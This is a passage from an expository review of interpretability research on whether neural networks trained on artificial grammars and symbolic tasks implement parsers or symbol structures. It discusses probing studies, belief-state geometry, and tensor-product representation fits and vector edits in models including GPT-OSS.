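Researchers have often warned that two systems with correlated representations may not compute in corresponding ways, a concern noted in *Representation biases* (2025). In the earlier example, the networks that output x + y and x − y have identical internal vectors and differ only in the computation that follows.

Sun and Toneva prove a limited connection. Leaving out some details, their first result has this form:

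distance between interpretations ≤ spread₁ + spread₂ + distance between vectors + errors

Here the spread is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. If each spread is 5 and the vectors differ by 0.1, the interpretations could still be more than 10 apart. Similar vectors are therefore good evidence of a shared algorithm only if the implementations of each algorithm differ little from one another.

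One of the errors measures how badly a linear map predicts a layer's vectors from the network's outputs. This error would be large for the counter, because the total can't be recovered from a yes or a no. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the counter and the flipper share an algorithm.

Conversely, a second result shows that if the vectors differ by more than the errors can explain, the interpretations must differ too. The size of that difference depends on how strongly small changes in a circuit affect its vectors. Here too, the interpretations may differ only at the level of detail chosen for the comparison.

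### Why the level has to be fixed

Two networks don't necessarily share an algorithm just because some description fits both, although that would be a simpler definition. Sun and Toneva show that it would make any two networks with the same outputs equivalent, since both fit the description "take the input and produce the right output", which has no intermediate steps. We could also run the two networks side by side inside a larger one and average their outputs. Each would then count as a simplified description of the larger network.

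Even if we fix the variables, a correspondence is still too easy to find when we allow any translation between them. If each network has a part it doesn't use, a sufficiently strange translation can pack all of the other network's intermediate values into that part. Sun and Toneva therefore limit which translations count.

In practice, researchers set the level for congruity through the changes they make to produce variants. The counter and the flipper have different interpretations if a variant of the counter has to keep the total, but the same one if it only has to keep track of whether the total is even. To find out whether two networks both group 7 − 4 − 2 as (7 − 4) − 2, researchers would need variants that preserve this grouping. If the variants only had to give the right answers, a network that groups it that way would share its interpretation with one that first adds 4 and 2.

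## What networks trained on artificial grammars contain

Researchers who train a network on a grammar they wrote themselves know every category and grouping in advance, and can calculate the best possible prediction at each point in a sentence. They have to guess what the grammar is when they look for one inside a network trained on English.

### Parsing a short string

This grammar generates only four sentences, but it is already awkward to parse:

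- S → XY
- X → ab | aba
- Y → ba | aab

One of its sentences is *abaab*. The standard way to find its structure is dynamic programming, which solves each small problem once, stores the answer in a table, and builds larger answers from the stored ones. CYK, the algorithm that Zanzotto and colleagues turned into matrix multiplication, works this way. If we number the gaps between letters from 0 to 5, the table for *abaab* looks like this:

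| Stretch | Letters | Category | Part of the final structure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | ab | X | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | ba | Y | No |
| 3 to 5 | ab | X | No |
| 0 to 3 | aba | X | No |
| 2 to 5 | aab | Y | Yes |
| 0 to 5 | abaab | S | Yes |

To fill in the last row, the parser needs an X that starts at 0 and a Y that starts where the X stops and ends at 5. The X from 0 to 2 combines with the Y from 2 to 5. The X from 0 to 3 would need a Y from 3 to 5, and there isn't one. Half of the entries don't end up in a complete parse, but the parser can't identify them until it has processed the rest of the string.

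Predicting a missing letter takes a second pass. Suppose a sentence has five letters and starts with *abaa*. The first pass, from small stretches to large ones, finds two possible X's at the start, *ab* and *aba*. The second pass works down from S and rules out *aba*, because the second phrase would then be a two-letter Y starting with *a*, which the grammar doesn't allow. So the first phrase is *ab*, the second is *aab*, and the missing letter is *b*. With probabilities in place of yes and no, these two passes make up the inside-outside algorithm, which gives the best possible prediction of a missing letter.

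### Categories that a probe can read

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained transformers on much harder grammars of the same general kind. Their hardest has seven levels, with three symbols at each level below the root, and each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level down. Half of its sentences are longer than about 247 letters, and it probably has more than 10⁸⁰ sentences in total. The networks were the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, and were trained to predict the next letter on almost five billion letters of freshly generated text. They could complete unfamiliar sentences grammatically most of the time, which they could not have done by memorising examples.

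The training text contained only letters, with no categories or brackets. Allen-Zhu and Li nevertheless trained linear probes to recover the categories above each letter from the networks' last-layer vectors. These are the percentages correct for the hardest grammar:

| Level of the category | Relative positions | Fixed attention | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the letters | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
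| Next level up | 97.5 | 98.2 | 49.9 |
| Next level up | 94.8 | 95.8 | 44.6 |
| Next level up | 92.9 | 93.2 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 93.5 | 93.5 | 68.6 |

The first network was a GPT-2 that used the distances between letters. The second used the same attention pattern for every text. The probes recovered far more from both than from the untrained network, so most of what they recovered came from training rather than from the probes' own flexibility.

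The networks also seemed to store each phrase's category near the end of the phrase, since it was readable from the vectors at or right next to the last letter. In *abaab*, that would put the X near the second letter and the Y near the fifth. To combine them into an S, the network would have to attend from the fifth letter back to the second. Allen-Zhu and Li found this kind of attention. After they subtracted the average attention for each distance, the letters at the ends of phrases attended most to the nearest ends of other phrases. They concluded that the networks largely mimic dynamic programming.

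### Does the network run the parser?

The probes show that the network encodes the categories, but it would take further evidence to show that the network computes them by parsing or that it uses them.

Allen-Zhu and Li probed for the categories in each sentence's true structure. A dynamic-programming parser may also store candidates that turn out to be wrong, such as the X covering *aba*. They point out that it doesn't have to store all of these, and that the true entries are enough to certify a sentence. But if a probe could recover both candidate X's after *aba*, and one of them weakened when the next letters ruled it out, that would be much more distinctive evidence of a parser than the true categories are.

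The network with fixed attention also weakens the argument from attention patterns. Each of its heads averages over a fixed number of preceding letters, so no head can pick out the end of the last phrase. Yet its categories were just as readable, and it learned the harder grammars better than the original GPT-2 design did. Attention between the ends of phrases therefore can't be necessary for having the categories. The fixed network may still have a parser, since the hand-built transformers of Nandakumar and colleagues run a bottom-up parser with attention that depends only on position.

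An interchange intervention would be a better test. One could replace the category stored at the end of the first phrase with a category from another sentence and check whether the category of the larger phrase and the predicted letters change as the rules require.

Even a successful intervention might not identify one algorithm. The parser can fill in its table in an enormous number of orders, and Allen-Zhu and Li think it is nearly impossible to find out which order a network uses. This matters less for a claim about grammar, because a description at Peacocke's level 1.5 would state which rules the network draws on without specifying the order.

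### How the categories arrive

A network can form categories that nobody gave it by using correlations in its training data. In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) studied random grammars in which every letter is equally far below the root of the tree. Their networks saw whole sentences and had to name the root symbol. If *ab* and *aba* both come from X, they are correlated with the root symbol in the same way. A learner can group strings with matching correlations, treat each group as a category, rewrite the sentences in terms of those categories, and repeat the process one level up.

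Parley and colleagues proved that an algorithm of this kind recovers the rules when the vocabulary is large enough, and calculated how much data it needs. In one setting with three levels of rules, the number of training sentences needed should grow as the fifth power of the number of symbols per level, so doubling the symbols takes 32 times as many sentences. Convolutional networks (which apply the same small filter all along the input) followed this prediction. Transformers followed the corresponding prediction in an easier setting, where doubling the symbols takes four times as many sentences.

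This evidence is indirect because it comes from counting training sentences, not from examining the network itself. It does offer some support, since a learner that ignores the hidden tree would need vastly more data. But a network built to resemble a parser followed the same curve with far fewer sentences, so we can't tell from the curve how a network parses. Parley and colleagues call it a conjecture that networks learn by this mechanism.

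In *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, Parley (2026) examined the internals of transformers that had learned to predict only the last letter of each sentence. The grammar had three levels of rules, with eight symbols at each level, and produced sentences of 8 to 27 letters with 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley tested the transformers on sentences in which every phrase had three parts, a shape found in only about one in 8,000 training sentences.

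The loss fell in steps, and Parley could calculate where each step should be. On the first plateau, the network's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 3.4 equally likely letters. It was relying on the last few letters, which don't show whether the final phrase has two parts or three. Once it recognised the phrase before the last one, it could often determine the number of parts, and its uncertainty dropped to about two letters. The later steps matched an ideal parser using two levels of the rules, and then all three.

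At each step, a probe began to recover the hidden category that the better prediction required. This is stronger evidence that the network uses the category than finding it in a finished network would be, because an unused category would have no obvious reason to appear just as predictions improved. In networks with 6 or 12 layers, a probe could recover the most abstract category by the middle layer, and the remaining layers gradually improved the prediction, as a second pass from the top down would.

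Many procedures analyse first and predict later, so the division into halves is weak evidence that the network uses inside-outside in particular. Three layers were enough when every training sentence had the same tree shape, and each layer completed one more step. When the shapes varied, three-layer networks never reached the final step, despite long training. The extra layers therefore seem to deal with the ambiguity, which is the purpose of the second pass in inside-outside.

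In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) found no such stages. They divided a grammar into subgrammars, such as the rules for everything that can come from X. In their experiments, small transformers improved on all the subgrammars at once, even when these were nested inside one another. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its successive parts, so its loss is the sum of the losses on those parts. The researchers proved that the loss on a whole grammar likewise splits into a sum over its subgrammars.

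They point to two differences from earlier work that found stages: their networks predict every letter, and some of their grammars are recursive. The first difference can't be the whole explanation, because Allen-Zhu and Li also trained their networks to predict every letter, and they report that categories became readable level by level during training. The studies also measure different things. A network can get steadily better at predicting every part of a sentence while the categories behind those predictions become readable one after another.

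Schulz and colleagues also tested whether a network applies the rule for a phrase in the same way wherever the phrase occurs, as a grammar does. They trained a small transformer on nested brackets and gave it two kinds of long context, one with many completed pairs in a row and one with more and more brackets left open. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same throughout. The network's error stayed low for the long rows but grew as more brackets were left open. Deep contexts are rare in training, so the network could have a very low average loss without a rule that works at every depth. Schulz and colleagues suspect that suitable weights exist but that training doesn't find them.

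The order of training can also affect a network's internal structure. When two-layer networks trained on one subgrammar for 20 rounds before the full grammar, the attention layers of separately trained networks became about 22 per cent more similar on full sentences, and the networks separated strings containing the subgrammar more clearly from strings without it.

### A grid that learned arithmetic

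*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (Wei, 2026) compares a trained neural cellular automaton with the parser's whole table. The automaton is a square grid of cells that all update repeatedly by the same learned rule. Each cell receives input only from its immediate neighbours and the letters that belong to its row and column. The automaton had 18,658 parameters and learned to distinguish legal arithmetic expressions from illegal ones. Training corrected the output of only one corner cell, which classifies the whole string.

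The cell in row 2 and column 5 corresponds to the stretch from the second symbol to the fifth, so the grid has the same layout as a CYK table. After training, the grid's values had a correlation of 0.71 with the table's entries for "this stretch is an expression", which accounts for about half of the variation. The correlation for untrained grids was about −0.09. For three other grammars, two for brackets and one for subject-verb agreement, trained grids had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.25, which account for about 5 to 6% of the variation.

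Freezing the cells that correspond to the table lowered accuracy from 100 to about 85 per cent, while freezing the other half of the grid changed nothing. This is causal evidence, which probes can't give, that the table-like half is useful, although the system can judge most strings without updating it. It doesn't show that each cell does the job of the matching table entry.

Wei reports perfect accuracy on strings of up to 1,000 symbols after training on strings of at most 12. The legal strings in that test were flat expressions, in which numbers and operators alternate. A finite automaton can check that, so the result does not support Wei's view that the performance is beyond any finite-state machine. The same network failed on brackets nested two deep. When the training data included deeper nesting, it handled purely nested expressions up to depth 10.

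The grid is not a copy of CKY, but it could still be an approximate parser. Wei argues that it is not an approximation, on the grounds that it repairs itself after damage. Part of the evidence for repair is trivial, because every run starts from a blank grid and receives the symbols again at each step, so wiping the grid only restarts the calculation. Recovery from random noise is more interesting, but approximations can recover too. For example, repeatedly replacing any positive number x with the average of x and 2/x approaches the square root of 2, and disturbing the number along the way only delays this. It is more useful to ask where the grid goes wrong.

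### Good networks with unhelpful parts

Many researchers expected networks trained on bracket languages to contain a stack. A stack holds the brackets that are still open, and a closing bracket removes the most recent one. In a transformer, a stack might appear as attention from each position to the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier studies had found such patterns.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers on two types of brackets nested up to four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not look like a stack. Across 40 random starts, the average difference between two networks' attention patterns on a test string was 2.20 or 2.27, depending on whether the networks received position codes, compared with 2.85 for random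 patterns.

Even a network with uniform attention can solve the task. If the first layer computes each bracket's type and depth, the second can count each opening bracket as +1 and its partner as −1, with a separate count for each type and depth. After `[()`, the round brackets cancel and only the square bracket remains, so an average over the whole string still preserves which brackets are open. When Wen and colleagues fixed the attention weights to be uniform and trained the rest of the network, accuracy exceeded 99 per cent.

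They proved that, under some simplifying assumptions about the first layer, a two-layer transformer can predict brackets perfectly at every length only if each matched pair cancels out. This is because inserting a matched pair doesn't change what may come next, so the strings with and without the pair belong to the same Myhill-Nerode group. Networks in which pairs came closer to cancelling also did better on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times as long as those in training, and adding a training penalty for incomplete cancelling improved the results further. The grammar could be seen in how the network's parts worked together, but not in the attention pattern.

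This is a reason for caution about the attention patterns in larger networks. Allen-Zhu and Li trained each of their networks only once, so it is unclear how much the patterns would vary between runs.

Researchers can also miss what a network stores if they look for the wrong kind of representation. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied the small recurrent networks mentioned earlier, in which the size of a vector records a symbol's position. The networks' task was to repeat up to nine random symbols. This isn't a grammar, but many grammars require a similar memory.

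Decimal notation works in much the same way. One can store the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 0.372 and change the second digit to 5 by subtracting 0.07 and adding 0.05. All three digits lie on one line, so no direction belongs to the second digit alone. Csordás and colleagues tried to change stored symbols in three ways. The table shows how often the network then produced the intended sequence, in per cent:

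| Units in the network | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each symbol | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Different sizes for each position | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

The two smallest networks solved the task at least 95 per cent of the time, but searching only for directions would have suggested that they stored nothing in an orderly way. All three methods work in the largest networks, so the success of one there doesn't rule out the others. The size-based method in particular may describe those networks less well than its score suggests.

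### States and beliefs

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test, based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, that doesn't require examining a network's internals. The network should allow the same continuations after two prefixes exactly when those prefixes leave the true automaton in the same state. Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on the turns of taxi rides in Manhattan, where each state is a location and a destination. The networks almost always proposed legal turns but often failed the test, and the street maps implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist. A network can therefore be right about nearly every next symbol without having recovered the automaton's states.

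But a prefix doesn't always determine the state of a grammar. If the four sentences of the small grammar above are equally likely, then after *aba* the first phrase is *aba* with probability 2/3 and *ab* with probability 1/3. An ideal predictor has to track these probabilities, which make up its belief state, and update them with every letter.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states and looked for belief states in the network's vectors (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*). Any belief about which state the machine is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For this machine, the beliefs that an ideal predictor can reach form a fractal. A linear map from the network's vectors to the triangle reproduced the fractal closely. With a second machine,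 the vectors also distinguished beliefs that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones.

Belief states contain more information than the states of an automaton because they record how likely each possibility is. They can also include information that the grammar leaves out. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed sentences containing errors into the training data, the network mostly completed correct beginnings correctly but continued faulty ones with further mistakes. The grammar has no rule for continuing an ungrammatical string, but a network has to track whether a sentence is correct or faulty to predict that mixture well.

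In another respect, belief states contain less than a grammar. Suppose two machines produce the same strings with the same probabilities, and neither has redundant states. Every prediction about the future is a linear function of the belief state, so a linear map turns one machine's belief states into the other's. Linear probes that recover one set can recover the other too, so they can't show which machine the network uses.

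An ideal predictor can also discard any information that no longer helps predict later symbols. In the subtraction grammars, this includes whether 7 − 4 is a unit, unless the network must also compute the answer.

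## Approximating a network's vectors with symbol structures

A probe extracts only one property from a vector. Researchers can also work in the opposite direction, using a sentence's symbols to calculate the whole vector the network should have for that sentence. They then replace the network's own vector with the calculated one and check whether the network still behaves correctly. This requires a formula that turns symbols and their arrangement into vectors.

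### Binding words to positions

The simplest formula gives each word a vector and adds the vectors. If *cats* is (1, 2) and *dogs* is (3, 1), then *cats chase dogs* and *dogs chase cats* both come to (4, 3) plus the vector for *chase*. The sum records which words appear but not who chases whom. We could distinguish the two sentences by giving *cats-as-subject* and *cats-as-object* unrelated vectors, but then a language model would need a separate vector for every combination of a word and a position.

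Smolensky's tensor product representation gives the positions vectors too. He calls the elements fillers and their positions roles. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply each number in the filler's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a small table. Let the subject role be (1, 1) and the object role (1, −1), and leave out the verb. For *cats chase dogs* we get:

| | First row | Second row |
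|---|---|---|
| *cats* as subject | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| *dogs* as object | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| Sum | 4, −2 | 3, 1 |

*Dogs chase cats* gives the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the two sentences no longer look the same. To recover the subject of *dogs chase cats*, we halve the numbers in each row and add them. The first row gives 2 + 1 = 3 and the second gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, and (3, 1) is *dogs*. Subtracting the second half from the first gives (1, 2), which is the object, *cats*. Adding the halves recovers the subject because it turns the subject role into 1 and the object role into 0, so the object's contribution disappears. Exact recovery is possible whenever no role's vector is a weighted sum of the others.

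A trained network has no reason to lay its numbers out in such a neat table. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, therefore use a slightly more general formula:

vector = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors of a filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication above, and Σ adds up the results for all pairs. W is a fixed set of weights that can mix, stretch and rotate the numbers, and b is a fixed vector. After this step the individual numbers may look meaningless, but the structure is preserved, so changing the subject from *cats* to *dogs* always adds the same vector, whatever the object is.

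The decimal code described earlier, which stores the digits 3, 7 and 2 as 0.372, is a special case of the formula in which the roles are the single numbers 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Because these roles are multiples of one another, no linear probe can recover a digit exactly, even though the stored number contains all the digits. The formula can therefore describe some codes that linear probes cannot fully decode. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) found that linear probes could not fully recover the symbols in some small recurrent networks, yet those networks worked almost perfectly with vectors calculated from the formula.

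### Replacing an encoder with a formula

McCoy and colleagues call their method DISCOVER. They first applied it to a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning *QMZ* into *ZMQ*. One half of the network, the encoder, reads the list and produces a vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the reversed list from that vector alone. They trained ten copies from different random weights, and all ten reversed every new list correctly. The method has three steps:

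1. Choose a set of roles, such as each letter's place counting from the left.
2. Adjust the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the formula's vectors are as close as possible to the encoder's.
3. Give the decoder the formula's vectors for new lists, and count how often it writes the whole answer correctly.

DISCOVER's second step never uses the decoder's outputs, whereas distributed alignment search trains its map to make swaps produce the right output. This difference makes it harder for DISCOVER to succeed by performing the algorithm's computation itself, which was the danger with flexible alignment maps.

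With roles that count from both ends, such as "second from the left and third from the right", the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time in all ten copies. Counting only from the right did nearly as well, but counting only from the left did poorly. The decoder has to start with the last letter, so an encoder that records positions from the end helps it. The Z in *QMZ* is then last, while the Z in *QMZVRK* is fourth from last. Roles that count from the left can't capture this difference, because Z is third in both lists and contributes the same vector to each.

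McCoy and colleagues then tested feed-forward networks, recurrent networks and two kinds of transformer on copying, reversing and interleaving lists. An ordinary transformer keeps a vector for every letter, so each vector may only need to hold one pair. They therefore added a version whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position, which must hold the whole list. With two-way roles, average accuracy exceeded 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and was 97.3 per cent in the other.

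Using more roles did not always improve the fit. Roles that name a letter's two neighbours, similar to the triplets in Rumelhart and McClelland's past-tense network, did worse than two-way roles in every case, although there were 729 neighbour roles and only 21 two-way roles. Giving all the letters the same role, which discards their order, failed on all three tasks. It worked fairly well only for networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

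### Sentences stored in a full stop

An early version of the method had less success with language. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) reported that the formula fitted recurrent networks trained on lists, but that standard sentence encoders of the time did not seem to learn robust structure.

McCoy and colleagues returned to language with seven large models, including GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. These models have no single vector for a sentence, so the researchers used the vector at the full stop, the first position where the whole sentence is available. They trained separate decoders to write out the preceding words from this vector and then gave the decoders the formula's vectors instead.

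| Text before the full stop | Accuracy with the model's vectors | Best roles for the formula | Accuracy with the formula's vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, verb and object | 100% | Subject, verb, object | 100% |
| List of three to five nouns | Usually above 85% | Places counted from both ends | Similar |
| Sentences with varied syntax | Usually above 50% | Places counted from both ends | Often much higher |

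For the varied sentences, syntactic roles such as "adjective of the object" did worse than plain word positions. McCoy and colleagues suspected that this was because the decoders had to output the words in order, so they trained new decoders to output a syntactic tree. Word positions still did better. It seems that the vector at the full stop mostly stores word order and the decoder computes the syntax from it. A decoder that produces correct trees is therefore poor evidence that the vector contained them.

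These experiments also can't show that the language models use this structure, because the decoders were new networks trained for the purpose.

### GPT-OSS on four symbolic subjects

To find out whether a language model uses the structure, McCoy and colleagues replaced the vectors inside GPT-OSS, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, and let it write the answers itself. The tasks came from arithmetic, logic, computer code and language:

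- solving problems such as 7 + −6 × 3
- choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises
- predicting the output of short Python programs
- turning active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions

The formula supplied the vectors for all the tokens (words, numbers or other symbols) that differed between problems, in all 25 layers. The best roles were based on the assumption that each token's vector also holds every earlier token. In *The spy helped the poet*, for example, the vector at *helped* would hold *spy* in a role meaning "subject noun, as stored at the verb". With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy on every task, with the largest gap in arithmetic.

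These roles help the formula a lot by supplying structure that GPT-OSS had to find by itself. In arithmetic, they record which operators have already appeared and whether a number is negative. In the language tasks, the researchers' own parsing program worked out each word's place. But roles based on word positions, which need no parser, did almost as well on the language tasks.

The arithmetic result also suggests that GPT-OSS can do the multiplication while writing the answer, even if it normally starts earlier. In the formula, each number contributes separately to a sum, so no direction in the vector can equal the product of two numbers. GPT-OSS still solved most of the problems from these vectors.

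### Editing one part of the sum

If a vector really is a sum of pairs, we can subtract one pair and add another. To turn *QMZ* into *QMU*, we subtract the contribution of Z in third place and add that of U in third place. This worked almost perfectly on the small networks that McCoy and colleagues tested. On GPT-OSS, they tried 31 types of edit and got the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Here are some examples:

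| Edit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Change 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, so the answer goes from −14 to −34 | 97.8% |
| Swap the positions of two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | 95.8% |

After the adjective edit, GPT-OSS responded to *The economists stopped the polite tourists* as if the input were *The polite economists stopped the tourists*. When moving a relative clause required a verb to change from singular to plural, GPT-OSS usually made that change.

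These edits count against Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the vectors in a sum can't cause anything, because removing one of these vectors and adding another has a specific, predictable effect.

But the edits are less independent of the earlier results than they seem. Moving *polite* changes the vectors of many tokens in every layer. If the formula already fits both sentences well, the edited vectors will be close to the ones GPT-OSS has for the new sentence, so it will respond as if it had read the new sentence. The edits also show that a contribution can be changed while the rest of the sentence's encoding stays as GPT-OSS produced it.

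Editing only the vectors at the affected words still worked almost as well for replacing one word with another, but much less well for moving a word to a new role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at the word itself and to spread information about structure over later tokens.

### Sentence structure or word order?

Moving an adjective changes its place in the string as well as its place in the structure, so the edits might work by changing word order alone. McCoy and colleagues tested this with pairs of edits such as these:

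- *The dancer behind the **popular** tutor recognizes the librarian* becomes *The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the **popular** librarian*.
- *The dancer recognizes the **popular** tutor behind the librarian* becomes *The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the **popular** librarian*.

In both cases, *popular* moves from fifth place to eighth. In the first, it moves from a phrase that modifies the subject to the object. In the second, it moves from the object to a phrase that modifies the object. If the edits only changed word order, the vectors for one edit should also work on the other sentence.

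| Sentences containing | Right edit for the sentence | Edit from the other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 94–100% | 0–7% |
| Relative clauses | 98–100% | 0–61% |

The result is clear for prepositional phrases. With relative clauses, the wrong edit always did worse than the right one, but it still worked 61 per cent of the time in one condition. GPT-OSS may represent those sentences partly by structure and partly by word order. Even so, its vectors during these tasks contain more syntax than the vectors at the full stops did.

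### Pairings the formula has not seen

A good fit doesn't show that a network combines fillers with roles systematically. If every filler and every role has its own dimension, each pair gets its own cell in the table, and W can turn that cell into any vector. The formula then amounts to a list of unrelated vectors, one for each pair. McCoy and colleagues confirmed this by building a network that used an unrelated random vector for every pair and showing that DISCOVER still fitted it well.

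They therefore withheld some pairings while fitting the formula, for example by leaving out every case of C in third place. The network itself had seen these pairings. The formula should be able to predict the network's vector for "C in third place" if the network builds that vector from the same parts as its others, but not if the vector is unrelated to them, because the fitting data would then contain no information about it.

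Even without any shared parts, the formula could sometimes succeed by elimination. Suppose the list is *AMCDQW* and the pairings of A, C and D with their positions are new. The known pairings put M, Q and W in place. The remaining three letters can fill the three gaps in six ways, so guessing succeeds one time in six. With n new pairings, the chance is 1/n!, where n! is the number of ways to arrange n things.

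When several pairings were new, the formula did much better than this in eleven of the twelve combinations of small network and task, in the middle layers of all seven language models, and in five of the six GPT-OSS tasks. It failed completely on the network with unrelated vectors. The researchers often had to add a penalty for using more dimensions than the formula needs. In three language models, the penalty raised accuracy on examples with five new pairings from zero to between 86 and 90 per cent. The penalty doesn't undermine the result, because it only steers the formula away from memorising pairs and can't create shared parts that the network lacks.

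Arithmetic was the exception among the GPT-OSS tasks. In the runs used to set the penalty, accuracy with two new pairings was only 43 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. GPT-OSS may represent numbers less systematically than words, but the test was also harder, because the researchers withheld three of the ten digits from each position and so could fit the formula to only seven.

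*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) looks for shared parts in a network trained on the board game Othello. It treats the 64 squares as roles and "mine", "the opponent's" and "empty" as fillers. A probe with this structure read the board with 99 per cent accuracy, as good as ordinary linear probes, and used 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. Using the probe to edit the network's representation of the board changed the network's choice of legal moves almost exactly as the rules require.

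Much of that saving would be possible without any shared structure. A probe that chooses among three fillers needs only two directions per square, because only the differences between the three scores matter, and this alone reduces the total to 65,536. The rest of the saving comes from describing the 64 squares with 52 dimensions. Edits based on the ordinary probes worked about as well. The result is consistent with a shared code for squares and colours, but successfully predicting new pairings would be stronger evidence.

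### Is the approximation evidence for limitivism?

McCoy and colleagues see their results as evidence against eliminativism, because networks that nobody designed around symbols seem to depend on symbol structures inside. This evidence is more direct than evidence from what networks can do. Griffiths and colleagues point out that a system's abilities no longer show that it should be described in symbols. McCoy and colleagues favour limitivism, the view that networks approximate symbol systems rather than implement them exactly.

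One of their reasons is that the edits to GPT-OSS worked only about 90 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, because GPT-OSS solves only 76 per cent of the logic problems even without edits, so some of the failures may be its ordinary mistakes. The researchers may also have chosen the wrong roles. For the transformers that sorted letters, the best roles they tried gave an accuracy of only 87 per cent. They suggest that these networks might have only roughly the right structure, or might have exactly that structure but with roles the researchers didn't try.

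McCoy and colleagues' stronger argument comes from the full stops. For sentences with varied syntax, the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71 per cent of sentences from the model's own vectors but 96 per cent from the formula's, even though it had been trained only on the model's. In their explanation, the model's vectors have a symbolic structure with imperfections, and the decoder learns to rely on that structure, so it does better when the formula supplies a version without the imperfections.

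The decoder must rely on something that the formula captures, or it would have decoded the formula's vectors wrongly. But the real vectors could contain an exact symbol structure together with other information. A language model uses the vector at the full stop to help predict what comes next, rather than to store the sentence for a decoder. Zhang and McCoy's formula explained more than 90 per cent of the variation in vectors from models built to summarise text, but for language models' full-stop vectors they report only that it explained more than 60 per cent. The unexplained variation might include information that is useful to the model but interferes with decoding.

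What the formula misses might also be noise, but it would depend on the text rather than vary randomly from one reading to the next, because the model computes its vector from the text. Perhaps *tall* contributes something different before *poet* than before *spy*, or the vectors have a role that the researchers left out. Comparing the 71 and 96 per cent can't distinguish these possibilities, because the formula removes all of them at once.

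The GPT-OSS tasks partly test this. The formula again replaced the model's vectors with clean ones. If imperfect symbols caused the model's mistakes in logic, this should have improved its score, but the score stayed within 2.4 points of the original 76 per cent. Most of those mistakes therefore seem to come from how GPT-OSS uses the vectors. The part of the vectors that the formula misses also seems to matter little for these tasks, so it could be noise or information that serves some other purpose.

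McCoy and colleagues do not settle which limit would make the symbol structure exact. They add finer numerical precision and less noise to Smolensky's candidates, which include more learning and more units. A direct test would vary one of these and check whether the formula's error shrinks predictably. Connectionists can accept that the structure is approximate and draw a different conclusion. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* argues that people and networks first use symbol systems as external tools, such as written equations, and then learn to approximate them internally.

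### What the choice of roles leaves open

DISCOVER can find only roles that someone proposes, and a set that fits may contain more information than the network's own roles. If a network tracks only each symbol's position from the left, roles that give its position from both ends will still fit, because the formula can be fitted without using the position from the right. McCoy and colleagues accept this limitation because they wanted to know whether networks have any structure of this kind, not exactly which one. Several other schemes for binding symbols in vectors are special cases of the formula, so a good fit doesn't show which scheme the network uses.

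This makes it hard to use the method to choose between grammars. In the two subtraction grammars, a number's role can be defined as its path from the top of the tree. The grammar that groups 7 − 4 − 2 as (7 − 4) − 2 gives the last number the same role in every string of two or more numbers, while the grammar that groups it as 7 − (4 − 2) does this for the first number. The roles are therefore close to positions counted from the right in the first grammar and from the left in the second. A network that only stored numbers by their distance from the end would seem to support the first grammar, even if it never treated 7 − 4 as a unit.

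The formula also describes only the vectors, not the steps that produce or use them. Networks usually have no component that computes a tensor product. Finding *polite* in the role of object adjective doesn't show how GPT-OSS assigned the word that role, or which rule the model then applied to make the sentence passive.

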